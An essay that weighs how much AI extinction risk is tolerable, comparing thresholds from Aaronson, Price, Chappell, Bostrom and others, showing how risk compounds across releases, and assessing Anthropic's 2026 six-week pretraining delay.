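OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and no catastrophe followed. This is very weak evidence that the risk was small, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has not shown that drunk driving is safe. Imagine someone who thought beforehand that the chance of extinction was equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. Survival was 90% likely in the first case and 99.99% likely in the second, so this person should now give the 10% figure a weight of

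0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9999) ≈ 47%,

down from 50%. The average estimate of the risk falls only from 5% to 4.7%.

People learned more by using the model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers drawn to their view of AI by "disappointment about GPT-5" that they might have misunderstood that view. If GPT-5 was less capable than people expected, it probably had very little chance of ending humanity. This conclusion is based on what the model could do, not on the fact that everyone survived, and it does not apply to a more capable successor.

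### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The best-known number comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter", named after the legendary scholar who trades his soul for knowledge, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

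Aaronson's main reason is curiosity. A future model might explain what came before the Big Bang, or why there is anything at all. He also mentions the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were protecting the world and, in his view, forced it to burn more fossil fuels. And he wants to see whether AI can help with climate change, war and other crises. Häggström presents this last hope as the reason for the 2%, but Aaronson makes it a separate point and mentions only knowledge in his definition. Someone who would accept a 2% risk to escape a larger danger might not accept it to learn about quantum gravity.

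A Faust parameter also doesn't measure how large the risk is. One of Aaronson's readers objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, and even the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% is above Aaronson's limit.

### Thirty-five releases

Häggström warns that a limit for one release is not a limit for all of them. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude or Gemini. After *n* releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction is

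1 − 0.98^n,

which passes 50% at the 35th release. (Häggström himself says only that a few dozen would be enough.) To keep the total for 35 releases down to 2%, the limit for each would have to be about 0.06%.

Compounding a 2% risk per release into a 51% risk over 35 releases seems to require the releases to be independent, like separate throws of a die, which is implausible. Developers use similar training methods for many models, so if those methods produce a harmless system once, they are more likely to do so again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The first release has a 2% risk, but the total after 35 releases is 38%. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the first release kills everyone and otherwise no release ever will, so the total stays at 2%.

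But the warning holds even if the risks of different releases are not independent. The formula is exactly right if, after surviving each release, people estimate the risk of the next one at 2%, given everything they have learned. The assumption that every release is exactly at the limit is more doubtful. Early models were probably far below it, and later ones could be far above it.

The total risk can also stay low if the individual risks shrink quickly. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who accept one extinction risk for a good reason will find reasons to accept others, until one of them causes extinction, so they should refuse now. This does not follow if each risk is half the one before. If the first were 2%, the total would never reach 4%. A reader adds that success with AI is not "just another draw", because it might make people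 safe from all later dangers. That could justify one large risk, but it would hardly justify a long series of them.

### A low bar for taking AI seriously

The philosopher Huw Price suggests a much lower limit. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Emergency rooms examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than doing an unnecessary examination. Price thinks that people who dismiss the danger from AI similarly need far better evidence than people who raise it.

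Price's main comparison is with the loss of *Challenger* and its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual chance at about one in 100 launches. For AI, Price takes a safer standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

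A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. But no developer could show that its model meets this limit. In the testing example, the tests would have to catch all but about one in 200,000 dangerous models. Requiring developers to meet Price's figure before release would therefore be close to a ban. The figure is easier to defend as the level above which people should take a risk seriously, which is the subject of most of his argument.

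The philosopher Richard Chappell argues for precaution using a less extreme number. He argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligent AI, and that nobody can be confident it is more than ten years away. He concludes that it is reasonable to give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. If people cannot be confident of surviving it, he thinks even a 1% chance of it arriving within a decade calls for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

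Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, not the chance of extinction. If it then had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. That still seems enough to justify the precautions he has in mind, which are much milder than a ban.

If the limit on tolerable extinction risk is low enough, it matters less which expert is right. The table sorts six estimates of that risk, including the safety researcher's 90%, the typical AI researcher's 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the engineer's 0.01%.

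| Limit | Estimates above it | Estimates below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5%, 1%, 0.38%, 0.01%, one in a billion |
| 2% (Aaronson) | 90%, 5% | 1%, 0.38%, 0.01%, one in a billion |
| 0.1% | 90%, 5%, 1%, 0.38% | 0.01%, one in a billion |
| One in 10 million (Price) | 90%, 5%, 1%, 0.38%, 0.01% | One in a billion |

Someone whose limit is 0.1% can call the risk substantial without choosing between 1% and 90%. An estimate near zero could change that judgment, since a risk of one in a billion is below even Price's limit. But to rely on such a figure, a developer would have to be almost certain that its safety argument contained no serious mistake. The difference between 1% and 90% matters when people decide what to do. A 90% risk could justify stopping almost regardless of what would be lost, whereas a 1% risk might justify only tests or a delay.

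### Doubts about the size of the risk

Some critics deny that the risk is large enough to need a justification. One of Chappell's critics replied that without specific evidence, the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%, and that current models lack abilities it would need. Another complained that nobody could prove a 2% forecast wrong. The first objection is weaker now that AI progress has sped up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI itself. This makes it more likely that very powerful AI will arrive soon, though not that it will be hostile.

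Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, people will have more time to notice and correct problems, so a single release is less likely to end in extinction. This is a good reason to estimate a low extinction risk for a product like GPT-5. It is less reassuring about a system that could do harm before anyone adopts it, for example while its developer is using it internally.

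*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares efforts to improve the distant future with efforts to help people now. On some plausible assumptions, the case for the distant future depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains. Anyone wary of such reasoning has a more general reason to question a limit of one in 10 million, especially if that limit relies on counting people who may live thousands of years from now.

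The doubt has little bearing on a 1% or 5% risk to people already alive. Price gives the same reply to the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which says that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could rule out almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to defend a particular view of the risk. He still agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high. He points out that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

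### Reasons to run the risk anyway

Other critics accept that the risk may be substantial but deny that it is unjustifiable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure diseases and even ageing. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. If AI gave them a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying for the rest of their lives, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy if

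(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits are break-even points for average life expectancy, which is only one part of the decision. For example, the simple model leaves out whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fortieth.

Bostrom then considers when to build superintelligence, since safety research can lower the risk during a delay, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of his examples, the best delay is less than ten years. He often favours building a capable system quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

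If AI would prevent every death, about 62 million a year, delaying it by a year loses far more lives than if AI would save five million a year. In that case, counting only people now alive, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is already below 0.8%, a year of safety research cannot lower it by that much.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that people also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since one person could then block any large project. Aaronson answers such demands by pointing out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right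 to introduce the printing press, electric power or cars. But none of those inventions had a serious chance of killing everyone, and people could restrict them later if they proved harmful.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious than Bostrom. They model a benevolent planner who can accept extinction risk in exchange for economic growth. This planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might give up advanced AI altogether if the risk could not fall to zero. The result depends on assuming a ceiling on the wellbeing people can get from growing wealth, which means growth can make up for only a limited risk of losing everything. Without a ceiling, the gamble can be worthwhile, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety. Bostrom's simplest model has no ceiling, because every extra year of life counts in full.

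Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would accept a "substantial risk of human extinction" rather than stop AI entirely. He argues that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. But murder victims would have died eventually too. Decker could answer that murder victims get nothing in return, whereas AI offers everyone a chance of immortality. His case for taking the risk would then rest on that chance rather than on the fact that everyone dies eventually.

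AI might also protect people from other dangers, and if it removed more risk than it added, building it would make extinction less likely. The benefit is limited by the size of those dangers. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites a 2017 estimate that misuse of biotechnology has between a 1.6-in-a-million and a 2% chance of causing human extinction within a century. Even at the top of that range, an AI that eliminated this danger would only just offset a 2% risk of its own.

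A company can also argue that stopping alone would achieve little. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if one careful company builds it and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If the careful company stops and its competitors carry on, the risk rises from 20% to 40%, so stopping is safer only if it has more than a 50% chance of making everyone else stop too. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop. The risk also remains substantial under this argument, since even the careful company would be taking a 20% chance with everyone's lives.

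### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has continued to build advanced AI, but on November 30, 2026, it announced that it was postponing pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

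Amodei wants to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

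None of these reasons involves a probability threshold. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices affect the chance. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he does not give a number. His proposed thresholds for regulation are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. He is right that the chance is not fixed, but a surgeon's skill also affects a patient's chance of dying, and patients still want to know that chance. In 2023, according to Häggström, Amodei put the existential risk at 10% to 25%, well above Aaronson's limit.

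Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI safe enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also doubts that Anthropic is doing enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

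If the delay has so little effect on when advanced AI arrives, it also does little harm. Even if AI would prevent every death, a three-day wait would mean about 510,000 more deaths, or one in 16,000 of the people alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is still worthwhile if the extra work lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but the company will be judging its own work.
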